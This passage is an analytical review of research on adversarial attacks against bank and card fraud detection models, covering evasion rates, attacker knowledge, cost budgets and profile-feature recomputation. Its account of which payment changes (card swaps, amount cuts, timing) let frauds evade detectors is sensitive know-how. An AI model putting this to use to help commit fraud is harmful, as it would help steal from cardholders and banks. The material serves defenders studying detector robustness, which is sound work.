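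An appendix tests the shortcut of changing the engineered features directly. On the older dataset, a gradient attack fooled a neural network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered frauds also fooled a random forest. The 16.1% and 63% figures are only roughly comparable because the two experiments used different frauds and different random forests. Still, a bank that relied on the feature-space test could easily have overestimated its safety.

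### What the evasion rate leaves out

The denominator includes only payments that the surrogate let through. When the attacker had no knowledge of the detector, the surrogate let through 58.5% of the planned payments in the first scenario. The random forest passed 63% of those, or about 37% of all planned payments.

With full knowledge, 100% evasion is almost guaranteed, because the attacker submits only payments that a copy of the detector has already passed. The attacker can also set the copy's cut-off conservatively, but this caution can reduce the amount stolen. In the third scenario, the fully informed attacker stole €7.7 million from the bank that used the random forest, slightly less than the €8.1 million stolen by the attacker with no knowledge. Against the neural network, full knowledge also increased the theft, from €14.0 million to €18.2 million.

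Carminati and colleagues call the third scenario the attacker's best strategy because it yields the most money. They also say the same total is at stake in every scenario, but their figures give totals of €4 million, €16 million and €24 million, with 1,600 planned frauds in each. Against the random forest, the third scenario still yields the largest share of its total, at 34% compared with 16% in the first, but its lead is much smaller than when measured in euros.

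A bank may also care more about noticing an attack than about catching each payment. In the first scenario, where the attacker had no knowledge, the random forest caught at least one payment in 93% of the attacks on individual customers, and XGBoost did so in 69%. If the bank freezes the account after the first catch, a detector that misses most of the payments can still limit the loss.

### Why knowing the features helped so little

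Carminati and colleagues conclude that knowing the feature definitions does not by itself give attackers a significant advantage. Against the random forest, this knowledge raised evasion from 63% to 65% in the first scenario and lowered it from 60% to 52% in the second. Against XGBoost, evasion rose from 80% to 84% in the first scenario and fell from 84% to 73% in the second. The knowledge helped in every scenario only against the active-learning detector, where it raised evasion by 6 to 10 percentage points.

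The conclusion is sound but limited, because the attacker with "no knowledge" was well prepared. That attacker guessed that the bank used counts, sums and averages over periods such as a day and a month. The guess was close because such features are standard in the literature. The older data came from the same bank, and the researchers had added artificial frauds to both datasets, so the surrogate and the detector had probably learned similar patterns of fraud. The test does show that a bank gains little by keeping the exact feature definitions secret from someone who can guess them roughly.

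Attackers at all four levels had at least a month of the victim's transactions, so the experiment can't show how much of the attack's success depends on this data.

### A loan model and 44 transactions on a live system

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony (2021) adapted three attacks on image classifiers to tabular data in which frauds are rare and the attacker can't control some fields. Their paper, *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, reports success rates of 100% and 13.6% against different targets.

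The 100% comes from the German Credit dataset, which holds 1,000 loan applications. Of these, 300 were rejected as risky, and the researchers treated those as the "frauds". An XGBoost model correctly flagged 82 risky applications in the test set, and each of the three adapted attacks got all 82 accepted.

Without the adaptations, the same attacks had a success rate of zero because they stopped as soon as a score fell below 0.5, the usual boundary between two balanced classes. The model rejected anything above 0.192, so the attack program counted an application that went from 0.7 to 0.4 as a success even though the lender would still reject it. Any bank that tests its own model with off-the-shelf software could make the same mistake and conclude that the model is robust.

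Cartella and colleagues also rounded values to valid ones and froze four of the 20 fields, including age and credit history. The attack's success rate stayed at 100%. In one case, the attack changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, which lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127. A lender could presumably check that field, so the result depends on a generous assumption about what an applicant can falsify. The loan data also lack a sequence of earlier transactions from which to recompute a profile.

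The 13.6% figure comes from a test in which the team used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a fraud detection system in production. The system gave 35 of them lower risk scores than the originals and accepted six without a human check. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 6% to 27%. The paper doesn't report how many of the originals the system would have accepted, so the alterations may not account for all six.

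The type of fraud is also unclear. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) describe the target as an insurance fraud system, but Cartella and colleagues withhold every detail of the use case for security reasons. The result is evidence that altered transactions can get past a deployed system, but it can't serve as an estimate for card payments.

### Learning from refused payments

A fraudster with a stolen card number usually has neither a bank's training data nor the cardholder's history. FRAUD-RLA, the attack that Lunghi and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to work without them. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program takes the features it can observe as input, chooses values for the ones it controls and submits the payment. The reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if not, and the program adjusts its next choice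 based on the result.

Someone attacking an image classifier can usually send many harmless queries before the real attempt. Here every query is a real fraud, so the success rate averages over all attempts, including the poorly crafted early ones.

Lunghi and colleagues tested a random forest and a neural network, each with an added rule that rejects payments with extreme values. The table gives attack success rates on simulated card payments, the only one of their three datasets whose features have a known meaning. Those features include profiles of customers and payment terminals. Mimicry is a comparison attack that draws values resembling genuine payments, and the table reports the results of its best version.

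| What the attacker sets | Random forest, first 300 | Random forest, first 4,000 | Random forest, mimicry | Neural network, first 300 | Neural network, first 4,000 | Neural network, mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15% | 75% | 86% | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Everything except terminal profiles | 12% | 53% | 57% | 64% | 91% | 60% |
| Everything except customer profiles | 32% | 74% | 66% | 79% | 92% | 75% |
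| Transaction fields only | 24% | 28% | 26% | 80% | 97% | 33% |

Only the last row resembles a raw-field attack, since the others let the attacker set a profile directly. The random forest missed 18% of ordinary frauds and the neural network missed 19%. Under the attack in the last row, the neural network let nearly everything through, while the attacker's success rate against the random forest was only 28% after 4,000 attempts. Letting the attacker see the profile values but not change them made no difference against the random forest. Lunghi and colleagues attribute this to the simulator, which creates customers and terminals independently.

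The models rank in the same order on the other two datasets, which are less like real payments. One is the anonymised European card data that Fok and colleagues attacked. Lunghi and colleagues randomly divided its components into controllable, known and unknown. When a quarter of the components were controllable, the success rate over 4,000 attempts was 64% to 69% against the random forest and 96% against the neural network. The other dataset consists of artificial clusters of points. When a quarter of its features were controllable, the random forest let through at most 7% of attacks if the classes were well separated and about 61% if they overlapped. The neural network let through at least 84% in both cases.

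These figures don't apply directly to a bank. The researchers balanced the data so that half the records were frauds, and the published precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 4% for both models on the simulated payments. If that rate were limited to 1% or less, the detectors would miss more frauds. The algorithm, as written, also draws the profile values before the attacker chooses the amount and never recomputes them, so an average that should include the new payment doesn't change.

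Other simplifications favour the attacker. FRAUD-RLA gets an immediate and truthful answer after each attempt, whereas a real bank may accept a payment and block the card after an investigation. Real detectors also change, and *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (2018), an earlier simulation with a learning fraudster, found that small, regular changes to the classifier made it significantly harder for the fraudster to learn a good strategy. Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA is not ready for use against a real system, partly because it can't handle categories or limits on how often a card can be used.

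### Does the attacker know the history?

Carminati and colleagues designed an attack of a kind that Lunghi and colleagues consider too laborious to use at scale, because the attacker has to get the victim's history through malware. The attacker also needs a bank dataset and might have to control the terminal, since many card detectors use terminal profiles as well as customer profiles.

Lunghi's doctoral thesis (2025) supports the first point with a model of fraudsters' behaviour, based on real industrial data, which indicates that fraudsters know little about the cards they steal. The objection seems right for card fraud, but it is much weaker for online banking, where someone who has taken over an account can read the past transfers in the banking application, as Carminati and colleagues point out. The two threat models therefore mostly describe different crimes.

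| | Carminati and colleagues | Cartella and colleagues | Lunghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields controlled | Amount and time | All fields not marked as non-editable | Transaction fields such as the amount; more in some tests |
| History known | At least a month of the victim's transactions | No separate history; the attacker has the training data | None in the strictest tests |
| Feedback received | The surrogate's verdict | The target model's output for loans; a surrogate's for the live system | Accepted or refused, after each fraud |
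| Attempts allowed | Free trials on the surrogate; 5 to 20 planned frauds per victim | No stated limit for loans; 44 submissions to the live system | Up to 4,000, each a real fraud |

A bank has to choose which of these attackers to train against because adversarial training typically protects only against the kind of attack used in training, as Lunghi and colleagues note in the 2023 paper. The Milan model is the natural choice for account takeover. The bank can move known frauds in time, change their amounts and recompute the profiles from the real history, which it already has. The Milan group later tested a defence of this general kind. Cartella and colleagues' attacker suits applications and other records with little history, provided the bank freezes the right fields and measures success at the cut-off it uses in practice.

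Stolen cards need an attacker who can't tailor each payment to a history. The min-max formula for raw fields doesn't describe such an attacker, because it finds the worst change δ for each payment using that card's actual past. A fraudster who doesn't know the history X has to choose one change that works well on average over the possible histories:

$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_{X}\big[J(\theta, f(x+\delta, X), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\max_{\delta} J(\theta, f(x+\delta, X), y)\big].$$

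The left side is the loss that this fraudster can cause, and the right side is the loss from a fraudster who knows every history. Suppose a detector refuses any payment whose z-score exceeds 4. One stolen card has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 28.3, so its limit is about 173. Another has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, so its limit is 60. A fraudster who knows both histories can take 173 and 60, for a total of 233. A fraudster who has to use the same amount on both cards can take 60 twice, or try 173 twice and have one payment refused.

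Training against the better-informed attacker is safer if it works, but it may reduce accuracy on ordinary payments to stop frauds that card thieves can't plan. When Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) applied the constraints of card fraud to several established attacks, choosing values at random worked better than all of them. Simple attacks are therefore a useful check, because if a detector fails against random changes to raw fields, even an unskilled attacker could evade it.

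None of the three attackers in the table makes extra purchases just to alter a profile. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) simulates something close to this, adding a few low-value transactions to a customer's record to fool a neural network. Such purchases cost the fraudster money, and failed payments can get the card blocked. At a 28% success rate, 2,880 of FRAUD-RLA's 4,000 payments fail. In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues ask how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat, which can't be worked out from success rates alone.

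## What the simulated attacker may change and what each change costs

Melo and colleagues let their simulated attacker change a fraudulent payment's amount, time, location, network details or card. Each change has an assigned cost, and a budget caps the total for one payment. The costs therefore determine which attacks the model learns from. If a change is easy for real attackers but has a high assigned cost, the model may never train on it.

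### The permitted changes

| Change | What the attacker may do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Replace connection details such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | Replace latitude and longitude | 4 |
| Time | Move the payment by less than a week, in either direction | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Scale it to anything from 2% to five times the original | Up to 26 |
| Card reset | Replace only the card's identifier | 33 |
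| Card switch | Replace the identifier and all the card's other attributes | 49 |

The cost of 49 for a card switch includes 33 for a reset and 16 for the other attributes. Melo and colleagues scaled the costs so that the largest possible attack costs 3 + 4 + 18 + 26 + 49 = 100.

Some fields have to change together. A new latitude with the old longitude could put the buyer in the ocean, so the attack replaces both, choosing from regions where the dataset has many transactions. Card attributes also depend on one another. The flags that record security-code checks, for example, follow different patterns at different issuers. A card switch therefore copies all the attributes of another card, picked at random from the data. This prevents the simulated attacker from combining the most trusted issuer from one card with the best security flag from another, which someone who buys stolen card numbers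 can't do either.

The list leaves out some things that real fraudsters do. The simulated attacker can't buy from a different shop, and because each attack alters a single payment, the attacker can't split 400 into four payments of 100. The list also allows some changes that may be impossible. For example, moving a payment three days earlier is possible only if the fraudster already had the card by then.

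### Why the costs apply to raw fields

Melo and colleagues assign costs to changes in raw fields because those are the changes that cost a fraudster something. This also lets the program calculate the cost of a raw change before it updates any engineered features, and skip the update if the attack is over budget.

If the costs applied to engineered features, the cost of lowering a transaction amount would depend on how many sums and ratios the bank's engineers had built from it.

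### The two formulas

The network, location and card changes have fixed costs. For the amount, Melo and colleagues use the scaling factor s, which is the new amount divided by the old one:

$$\text{cost}_{\text{amount}} = c_{\text{amount}} \times \begin{cases} \ln s & \text{if } s > 1 \\ \ln(1/s) & \text{if } s \le 1 \end{cases}$$

For a time shift of δt milliseconds, the cost is

$$\text{cost}_{\text{time}} = c_{\text{time}} \times \ln(|\delta t| + 1).$$

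The two constants are not reported, but they can be estimated from the maximum costs if each maximum falls at the end of the permitted range. For the amount, the highest-cost change is then a cut to 2% of the original, because ln 50 is 3.91 and ln 5 is 1.61. This makes c_amount equal to 26/3.91, or 6.65. A week has 604.8 million milliseconds, whose natural logarithm is 20.22, so c_time is 18/20.22, or 0.89. Using a different logarithm base would change the constants but not the costs.

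Take the payment of 400 from the running example. Cutting it to 120 gives s = 0.3, and 6.65 × ln(1/0.3) is 8.0. A six-hour delay is 21.6 million milliseconds, and 0.89 times the logarithm of that is 15.0. The same calibration gives these costs for other changes:

| New amount, from 400 | Cost | Time shift | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10.7 | 1 second | 6.2 |
| 800 | 4.6 | 1 minute | 9.8 |
| 200 | 4.6 | 1 hour | 13.4 |
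| 120 | 8.0 | 6 hours | 15.0 |
| 40 | 15.3 | 1 day | 16.3 |
| 8 | 26.0 | 1 week | 18.0 |

The amount formula doesn't quite match its explanation. Melo and colleagues write that any change of amount involves trial and error, which may get cards blocked, but that a larger amount brings extra profit while a smaller one always loses some. They say the penalty therefore grows rapidly as s falls. Yet the printed formula gives the same penalty, 4.6, for halving the amount and for doubling it. Reductions do get a larger penalty for the same change in money. On a payment of 400, the penalty is 4.6 for subtracting 200 and only 2.7 for adding 200. But a fraudster who doubles that payment gains 400 if it goes through, and one who halves it gives up 200, so profit can't easily justify equal penalties for doubling and halving.

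A cost model for boosted trees can assign different costs to raising and lowering the same feature. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) let an expert rate the cost of each change as negligible, low, medium or high. The ratings set how far each value may move in each direction during training. In a test on detecting spam links on Twitter, the cost of evading their best model was 10.6 times the cost of evading an ordinary model.

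The time formula gives a one-minute delay a cost of 9.8, more than half the cost of a full week, and doubling any longer delay adds only about 0.6. This happens because the formula measures time in milliseconds. If it used hours and still reached 18 at one week, a minute would cost 0.06 and six hours 6.8. With milliseconds, an attacker with a budget of 5 could delay the payment by only about a quarter of a second. These costs don't match the risk to a fraudster, who loses almost nothing by waiting a minute but, by waiting several days, gives the cardholder time to notice the theft and block the card.

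### What each budget allows

Melo and colleagues use budgets of 30, 65, 82 and 100 in their main training experiments.

| Budget | What fits |
|---|---|
| 30 | No change of card. A cut to 2% of the amount with a new location (30), or a cut from 400 to 120 with a six-hour delay (23.0) |
| 65 | A card reset with 32 left for other changes, or a card switch with 16 left |
| 82 | A card switch, the largest change of amount, a new location and a new network, with no time shift |
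| 100 | Every change at its maximum |

The smaller amount and the six-hour delay leave 7.0 of the budget of 30, and a new location and a new network together cost almost exactly that. Without rounding, all four changes total 30.04, slightly over the budget. Shortening the delay to five hours brings the total down to 29.9, which is within the budget.

The important threshold is 33, the budget needed for a card reset. Below it, the attacker can disguise the payment but must use a card whose history the bank already knows. At 33, the attacker can escape that history by resetting the card's profile features. When Melo and colleagues tried random attacks at different budgets, resets and switches stood out as very effective. Raising the budget from 65 to 82 makes less difference, because 65 already allows every kind of change and the extra 17 only permits larger combinations.

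The cost assigned to a reset is therefore one of the most consequential numbers in the experiment. Had it been 25, an attacker with a budget of 30 could have switched to a new card, and the "moderate" attack would have been much more dangerous. Melo and colleagues interviewed domain experts about the relative importance of the changes, and they describe the resulting values as well motivated but illustrative. No data from observed fraud confirms that getting a new card is about four times as hard for a fraudster as cutting a payment by 70%.

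### A fraudster wants profit

A real fraudster wants money and will spend more to protect a large payment than a small one, whereas the cost table assumes an attacker who wants to evade the model and has a fixed budget for doing so. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, build an attack model on this difference.

Their cost-bounded attacker resembles the one with a cost budget. For a payment x, this attacker looks for any feasible altered payment x′ that the model misclassifies and whose cost c(x, x′) is at most ε. The utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain g, which for a card payment is the amount. The utility of a successful attack is its profit,

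$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x, x'),$$

and the attacker goes ahead only if that profit is at least some margin τ. If the attack leaves the amount alone, then g(x′) = g(x) and the condition becomes

$$c(x, x') \le g(x) - \tau.$$

So a profit-seeking attacker also has a budget, but a different one for each payment.

Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender shouldn't treat all successful attacks as equally bad. The slides for their paper give the example of a fraudster who disguises a payment with a different card ($20), a new email address ($0.50) and a different billing country ($14). The disguise costs $34.50 in total, so the fraudster would make $232.50 on a payment of $267 but lose $6.50 on a payment of $28. A fixed budget of $35 would allow the attack on either payment.

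Pricing the changes in money can also reverse the order of the options in the running example. Suppose the 400 is in dollars, another stolen card costs $20, and every option gets past the model.

| Option | Cost in Melo and colleagues' units | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 400 with another stolen card | 33 or 49 | $380 |
| Pay 120 with the same card | 8.0 | $120 |
| Pay 8 with the same card | 26.0 | $8 |

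The option that uses the most units earns the most money. The comparison somewhat overstates the new card's advantage, because a fraudster who pays 120 can come back for more, and because a card has value beyond its purchase price. Lunghi and colleagues point out that fraudsters have a limited supply of cards that may be blocked, so they need successful frauds from the start. A card used to rescue one payment can't be used fresh for another. Even so, a cut to $8 is a poor substitute for a $20 card, and a budget of 30 allows the cut but not the card.

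### Training against the wrong motive

Kireev and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker on two datasets: IEEE-CIS, which contains online payments, and HomeCredit, which contains about 300,000 home-loan applications. On IEEE-CIS, the attacker could change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20, a price based on darknet marketplaces. On HomeCredit, the attacker could change 28 of the 33 fields. Changing the application hour cost $0.10, and a fake diploma cost $1,000. The attacker's gain was the size of the loan.

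The attack changes one field at a time, choosing the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. On IEEE-CIS, successful attacks against undefended models earned an average of roughly $10 to $125, depending on the model. The highest average was against TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, and nearly every attack on it succeeded.

They then trained TabNet models against each kind of attacker and attacked them with both. Cost-bounded training worked against a cost-bounded attacker, who had substantial success only after spending more than the defender had assumed. Against a profit-seeking attacker, the results depended on the data:

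- On IEEE-CIS, cost-bounded training helped, and a larger training budget helped more. At a budget of $30, however, it reduced accuracy so much that the defender would have done better to blank out the three editable fields.
- On HomeCredit, it gave little improvement over ordinary training, and with some settings the attacker's profit went up.

The first result arises because all three changes on IEEE-CIS together cost $20.30, so an attacker with $30 can set those fields freely and a robust model can't rely on any of them. Blanking out the fields directly prevents the model from using them, and gave an accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 75.5% for the ordinary model. A bank can't handle card switches as easily, because it would have to discard every feature based on the card's history.

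Profit on HomeCredit rises partly because Kireev and colleagues average it over successful attacks only. If training stops attacks on small loans but not on large ones, the average goes up even though the attacker earns less in total. But that would still show the weakness of a fixed budget, which protects small and large loans equally.

Utility-bounded training replaces the fixed ε with g(x) − τ for each example, or zero if that is negative. With τ at $50, training leaves a $28 fraud unchanged but allows changes costing up to $950 to a $1,000 fraud. This improved resistance to both kinds of attacker on both datasets. On HomeCredit, a margin of $1 million lowered the attack success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-bounded training when the defender doesn't know the attacker's objective.

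The recommendation is less well supported for card fraud, because the main experiment doesn't let the attacker change the amount. An additional test on IEEE-CIS did, at a cost of one dollar for each dollar added, so raising the amount could help fool the model but couldn't increase the profit. Utility-bounded training still beat no defence, but the strictest versions were no longer reliably the best, probably because the training had assumed fixed amounts. The experiment also treats the editable fields as independent, so buying a $20 card changes the card type without resetting any profile. Melo and colleagues model a change of card more realistically, though their attacker's motive is less realistic than the one Kireev and colleagues use.

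### If the costs are wrong

Dollar prices are also estimates, though they look more objective than expert scores. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) prices individual values separately on IEEE-CIS. A Yahoo address costs $0.12 from an online seller, and an EarthLink address costs $50 because it requires an internet subscription. Some domains no longer accept new users, so their price is infinite. Separate prices let the detector keep treating an expensive or unobtainable address as a sign of an honest customer.

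Cheap changes alone can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. With a budget of $10, too little for a new card, the attack reduced a LightGBM model's accuracy from 81.2% to 53.9% on data where half the payments were frauds. Kireev and colleagues then had a neural network learn a numerical encoding of the categories under attack, and gave that encoding to LightGBM. The resulting model scored 79.3% on clean data and 78.5% under attack. They leave open what happens when the assumed costs are wrong.

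In the earlier paper, Kireev and colleagues argue that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs in that case, since a model that withstands an attack at a low cost also withstands it at a higher one. This is correct if the model withstands every attack within the attacker's budget. But lower cost estimates put more attacks within that budget, and training against them can reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that allowing larger changes in training generally lowered accuracy and raised the false positive rate, and didn't always make the trees more robust. They had to try 19 cost settings to find a good balance.

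In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) study linear classifiers whose users incur a cost to alter their own data. They prove that for any two different sets of relative costs, however similar, there is some population on which a classifier that is perfect under the first may do no better than chance under the second. The proof uses a worst-case population and doesn't cover boosted trees, so it is little guide to how much a typical bank would lose. Their remedy does carry over, which is to train against the worst case in a set of plausible costs instead of relying on one estimate.

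Melo and colleagues vary the budget but keep a single cost table. Raising every cost by half would have the same effect as lowering the budget by a third, so their experiments cover errors in the overall level of costs but not in relative costs, such as a card reset that should cost less than a large cut in the amount. A bank could check this by repeating the training with a reset cost of 10 or 20.

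What each change costs the attacker may also shift once the bank deploys the model. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give an example from university admissions: when colleges made standardised tests optional, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In their simulations, a classifier that anticipated such shifts did slightly worse at first but had a lower total loss over two rounds of decisions. They didn't study fraud, but stolen cards also have a market price, and a detector that makes old cards harder to use could raise demand for fresh ones.

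## Carrying a raw change through to the engineered features

A cost budget limits how the simulated attacker can change a payment's raw fields, but the model scores engineered features. A program therefore has to work out how some 250 features change before the model can score an altered payment. Melo and colleagues do most of this attack propagation with exact arithmetic. The main exception is that they estimate how a change of time affects the profile features.

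Their pipeline applies the changes in a fixed order. It replaces fields such as the IP address and location, shifts the time, changes the amount, and resets the card's profiles if the attack uses another card. It then recalculates ratios and z-scores from the updated values. The table shows these steps for the 400 payment, assuming the cardholder buys nothing else in the meantime. The values in the table are correct, but the pipeline would only approximate them after the delay.

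| Step | 24-hour count | 24-hour sum | z-score | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payment | 3 | 560 | About 12 | |
| New IP address and location | 3 | 560 | About 12 | Exact |
| Six-hour delay | 2 | 460 | About 12 | Approximate |
| Amount cut to 120 | 2 | 180 | 2.1 | Exact |
| Card reset | 1 | 120 | Default value | Exact if the new card has no history |

### Fields that affect only their own row

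For a new IP address or location, the program replaces the old value and recalculates the features that use it and are computed from that transaction alone, such as the country of the address. A new time also changes some features this way, such as the hour of the day. These results are exact because they don't depend on any other transaction.

The effect of a new IP address depends on how the bank groups its profiles. The detectors that Carminati and colleagues attacked also use counts and sums by IP address, and a feature for whether the address is new. With features like these, a new address puts the payment in a different group, and the program needs that group's history to recompute them. Melo and colleagues describe profiles grouped by card and by merchant, so a new IP address doesn't change which groups the payment belongs to.

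### Changing the amount

If a payment of a becomes a payment of a′ and the window still covers the same payments, the new sum is

$$S' = S - a + a'.$$

Melo and colleagues give the example of an hourly sum of 1,200 that includes a payment of 100. If the attacker lowers the payment to 50, the sum becomes 1,150. In the running example, cutting the amount from 400 to 120 without a delay changes the 24-hour sum from 560 to 280 (560 − 400 + 120). After the six-hour delay, the same calculation gives 460 − 400 + 120 = 180.

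The paper doesn't write out the rules for other profiles, but they follow from the definitions. A count n doesn't change, because the payment is still there. A mean m is S/n, so

$$m' = m + \frac{a' - a}{n}.$$

Without the delay, the mean of the three payments in the 24-hour window falls from 186.7 to 93.3. For a standard deviation, the program also needs Q, the sum of the squared amounts. It can recover Q from the count, mean and standard deviation of the same window, then update it in the same way as the sum:

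$$Q' = Q - a^2 + a'^2, \qquad \sigma' = \sqrt{\frac{Q'}{n} - m'^2}.$$

The running example's z-score doesn't need this, because its mean of 60 and standard deviation of 28.3 cover only the four earlier purchases. The new z-score is (120 − 60)/28.3 = 2.1.

The same attack changes the z-score much less at a bank that includes the new payment in the mean and standard deviation. The five payments then have a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 138.3, so the z-score of the 400 payment is only 1.97. Cutting the amount to 120 lowers the mean to 72, the standard deviation to 34.9 and the z-score to 1.38. No payment among five can have a z-score above 2 under this convention, because an extreme amount also inflates the standard deviation.

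The method of differences needs an invertible operation, so that the program can take one payment back out. Melo and colleagues say that the method works for sums "and other associative operations", but associativity isn't enough. It means only that the grouping doesn't affect the result, as in (2 + 3) + 4 = 2 + (3 + 4). Tangwongsan, Hirzel and Schneider (2020), in *In-Order Sliding-Window Aggregation in Worst-Case Constant Time*, list sums, counts, means and standard deviations as invertible, but maxima and minima only as associative.

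In the running example, the largest purchase in the last 24 hours is 400. If the attacker cuts that purchase to 50, the largest becomes 100, which can't be computed from the old maximum alone. Raising an amount causes no difficulty because the new maximum is the larger of the old maximum and the new amount.

*Railgun* (Gomes, Oliveirinha and colleagues, 2021) describes what a Feedzai engine for live profiles stores to keep each type up to date. The last column adds whether the feature values alone are enough to replace one payment with an altered version.

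| Profile | Stored with the current value | Are the feature values enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Nothing | Yes |
| Sum | Nothing | Yes |
| Mean | The count | Yes, with the count |
| Standard deviation | Three running figures | Yes, with the count and mean |
| Maximum or minimum | A queue of values | Not always |
| Number of distinct values, such as addresses | A count for each value | Not always |

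A distinct count fails for a similar reason to a maximum. Removing a payment made from an address lowers the number of distinct addresses only if no other payment in the window came from that address. Melo and colleagues don't say how many of their features are of these types, or how they update them.

### Resetting a card

For a card reset, the program returns every profile grouped by card to its base value. The count becomes 1 because this payment is the only one in the window, and the sum becomes 120, the payment's amount. Merchant profiles don't change because the merchant is the same.

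The z-score is undefined for a card with fewer than two earlier purchases, because with none there is no mean to subtract and with only one the standard deviation is zero. Banks have to handle this for every new customer, so the feature plan will already contain a default, but the choice of default affects the attack. If it is zero, a payment of 5,000 on an unused card gets the same z-score as an exactly average purchase. If the bank marks the value as missing, the model can learn how risky it is when a payment has no history behind it.

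### Why a change of time is harder

Gomes and colleagues define a window of length w, evaluated at time T, as all events with a time t such that T − w ≤ t < T. For a sliding window, T is the moment just after the new payment arrives. Delaying the payment moves both ends of the window, so that

$$S' = S - (\text{amounts that drop out}) + (\text{amounts that come in}).$$

For the six-hour delay, the sum is 560 − 100 + 0 = 460, because the purchase of 100 goes from twenty to twenty-six hours old and no longer counts. If the cardholder had spent 50 during the delay, the sum would be 510 and the count would still be 3.

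When the amount changes, the program finds both the old and the new amount in the payment's own record. For a delay, it needs the times and amounts of other payments, but the record holds only summaries of those. It also has to repeat the calculation for every window length, for both the card and the merchant. Gomes and colleagues mention fraud profiles that cover days, months and sometimes years.

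The features don't all move in the attacker's favour. If the fraudster waits 25 hours to make the payment of 120, the 24-hour count falls to 1. But if the mean and standard deviation cover the past seven days, the six-day-old purchase of 20 drops out of that window. The remaining three purchases have a mean of 73.3 and a standard deviation of 18.9, which raises the payment's z-score from 2.1 to 2.5.

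### An hourly table for busy groups

Melo and colleagues estimate the effect of a time shift in two ways, depending on the size of the group. For a large group, such as all of an electronics retailer's customers in the last month, they assume the profile changes mainly because other people's payments come and go. They store the profile's mean value for each hour in a table. If an attack moves a payment from 14:20 to 20:20, the program looks up the mean for the hour beginning at 20:00.

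This should work well for a long window at a busy shop. If the shop had 90,000 payments in the last month, adding or removing one payment changes the count by about 0.001%. The table is less suitable for short windows, where a profile can change greatly within the hour. A count over the last five minutes might triple when a sale starts at 20:30, but the table gives the same value before and after.

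Gomes and colleagues reject a similar simplification for live fraud detection. Many data-processing systems replace a true five-minute window with fixed windows that start, for example, once a minute. Suppose a rule blocks a card that makes more than four payments in five minutes. Five payments can occur within five minutes without all falling in the same fixed window, so the rule doesn't block the card. Sophisticated fraudsters can also time their payments around the predictable window start times. They can't exploit the hourly table this way because the bank uses it only to generate training examples, but those examples may misrepresent well-timed payments.

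### A profile estimator for small groups

An hourly average is of little use for one person's card, where a single purchase can change a count from 2 to 3. Here Melo and colleagues train a profile estimator. To build its training data, they take transactions, move each one several times and calculate the resulting profiles exactly from the full data. Each example contains:

- **Inputs:** the transaction's raw and engineered features before the move, and the length of the delay, which is negative if the transaction moves to an earlier time.
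- **Targets:** the exact profile values after the move.

Once trained, the estimator needs only the original record and a proposed delay, so the program no longer has to fetch the card's other transactions each time it tries a new hour.

Melo and colleagues draw training delays of between one minute and one week, in either direction, so that the logarithm of the delay is uniformly distributed. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the share of delays shorter than an hour is ln 60/ln 10,080, or 44%. About 34% fall between an hour and a day, and 21% between a day and a week. If every delay were equally likely, only 0.6% would be shorter than an hour, and the estimator would have few examples for learning about windows of a few minutes.

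The estimators are themselves boosted trees, trained with LightGBM. Melo and colleagues describe the method as one regression model with several outputs, but from their account of the experiment, they seem to have trained a separate model for each profile. They tuned the settings on a single profile and reused them for the rest.

### Which profiles survived

To judge the estimators, Melo and colleagues used R-squared on the test period. If y is a true profile value, ŷ its estimate and ȳ the average of the true values, then

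$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}.$$

A perfect estimator has an R-squared of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R-squared of 0. The estimators' scores were compared with those of a baseline that leaves the profile unchanged after the move. This comparison is necessary because a monthly count barely changes when a payment moves by a few minutes, so the baseline may also score high.

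Their second measure was the residual range, which is the largest error minus the smallest, divided by the profile's standard deviation. It is sensitive to occasional bad estimates that R-squared can average away. Suppose two payments each have a count of 3 before a delay, and their true counts after it are 2 and 3. If the estimator predicts 2.5 for both, its R-squared is 0, compared with −1 for the baseline, which predicts 3 for both. The estimator's errors differ by 1 and the standard deviation of the true counts is 0.5, so its residual range is 2.

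Some profiles had a high R-squared and others a low one, but the paper doesn't report the values or how many profiles were in each group. Melo and colleagues removed the poorly estimated profiles and retrained the ordinary fraud model without them. Its performance didn't fall significantly, so they left those profiles out of all later experiments.

This is good evidence that the dropped features were redundant on unaltered payments, which isn't surprising, since many of the roughly 250 features were versions of the same sums and counts. The test doesn't show whether they were also redundant under attack. A bank might want to keep a profile that is hard to estimate from the payment's own record, because a fraudster may also find it hard to predict.

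### When estimates don't fit together

Melo and colleagues don't discuss what happens when the estimates for one payment are inconsistent, but it follows from how regression works. A regression model normally minimises squared error, so its best prediction is the average outcome among payments with the same inputs. Suppose the inputs don't show when the earlier purchases took place, and there is an even chance that a delay will move the 100 out of the 24-hour window.

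| | Count | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
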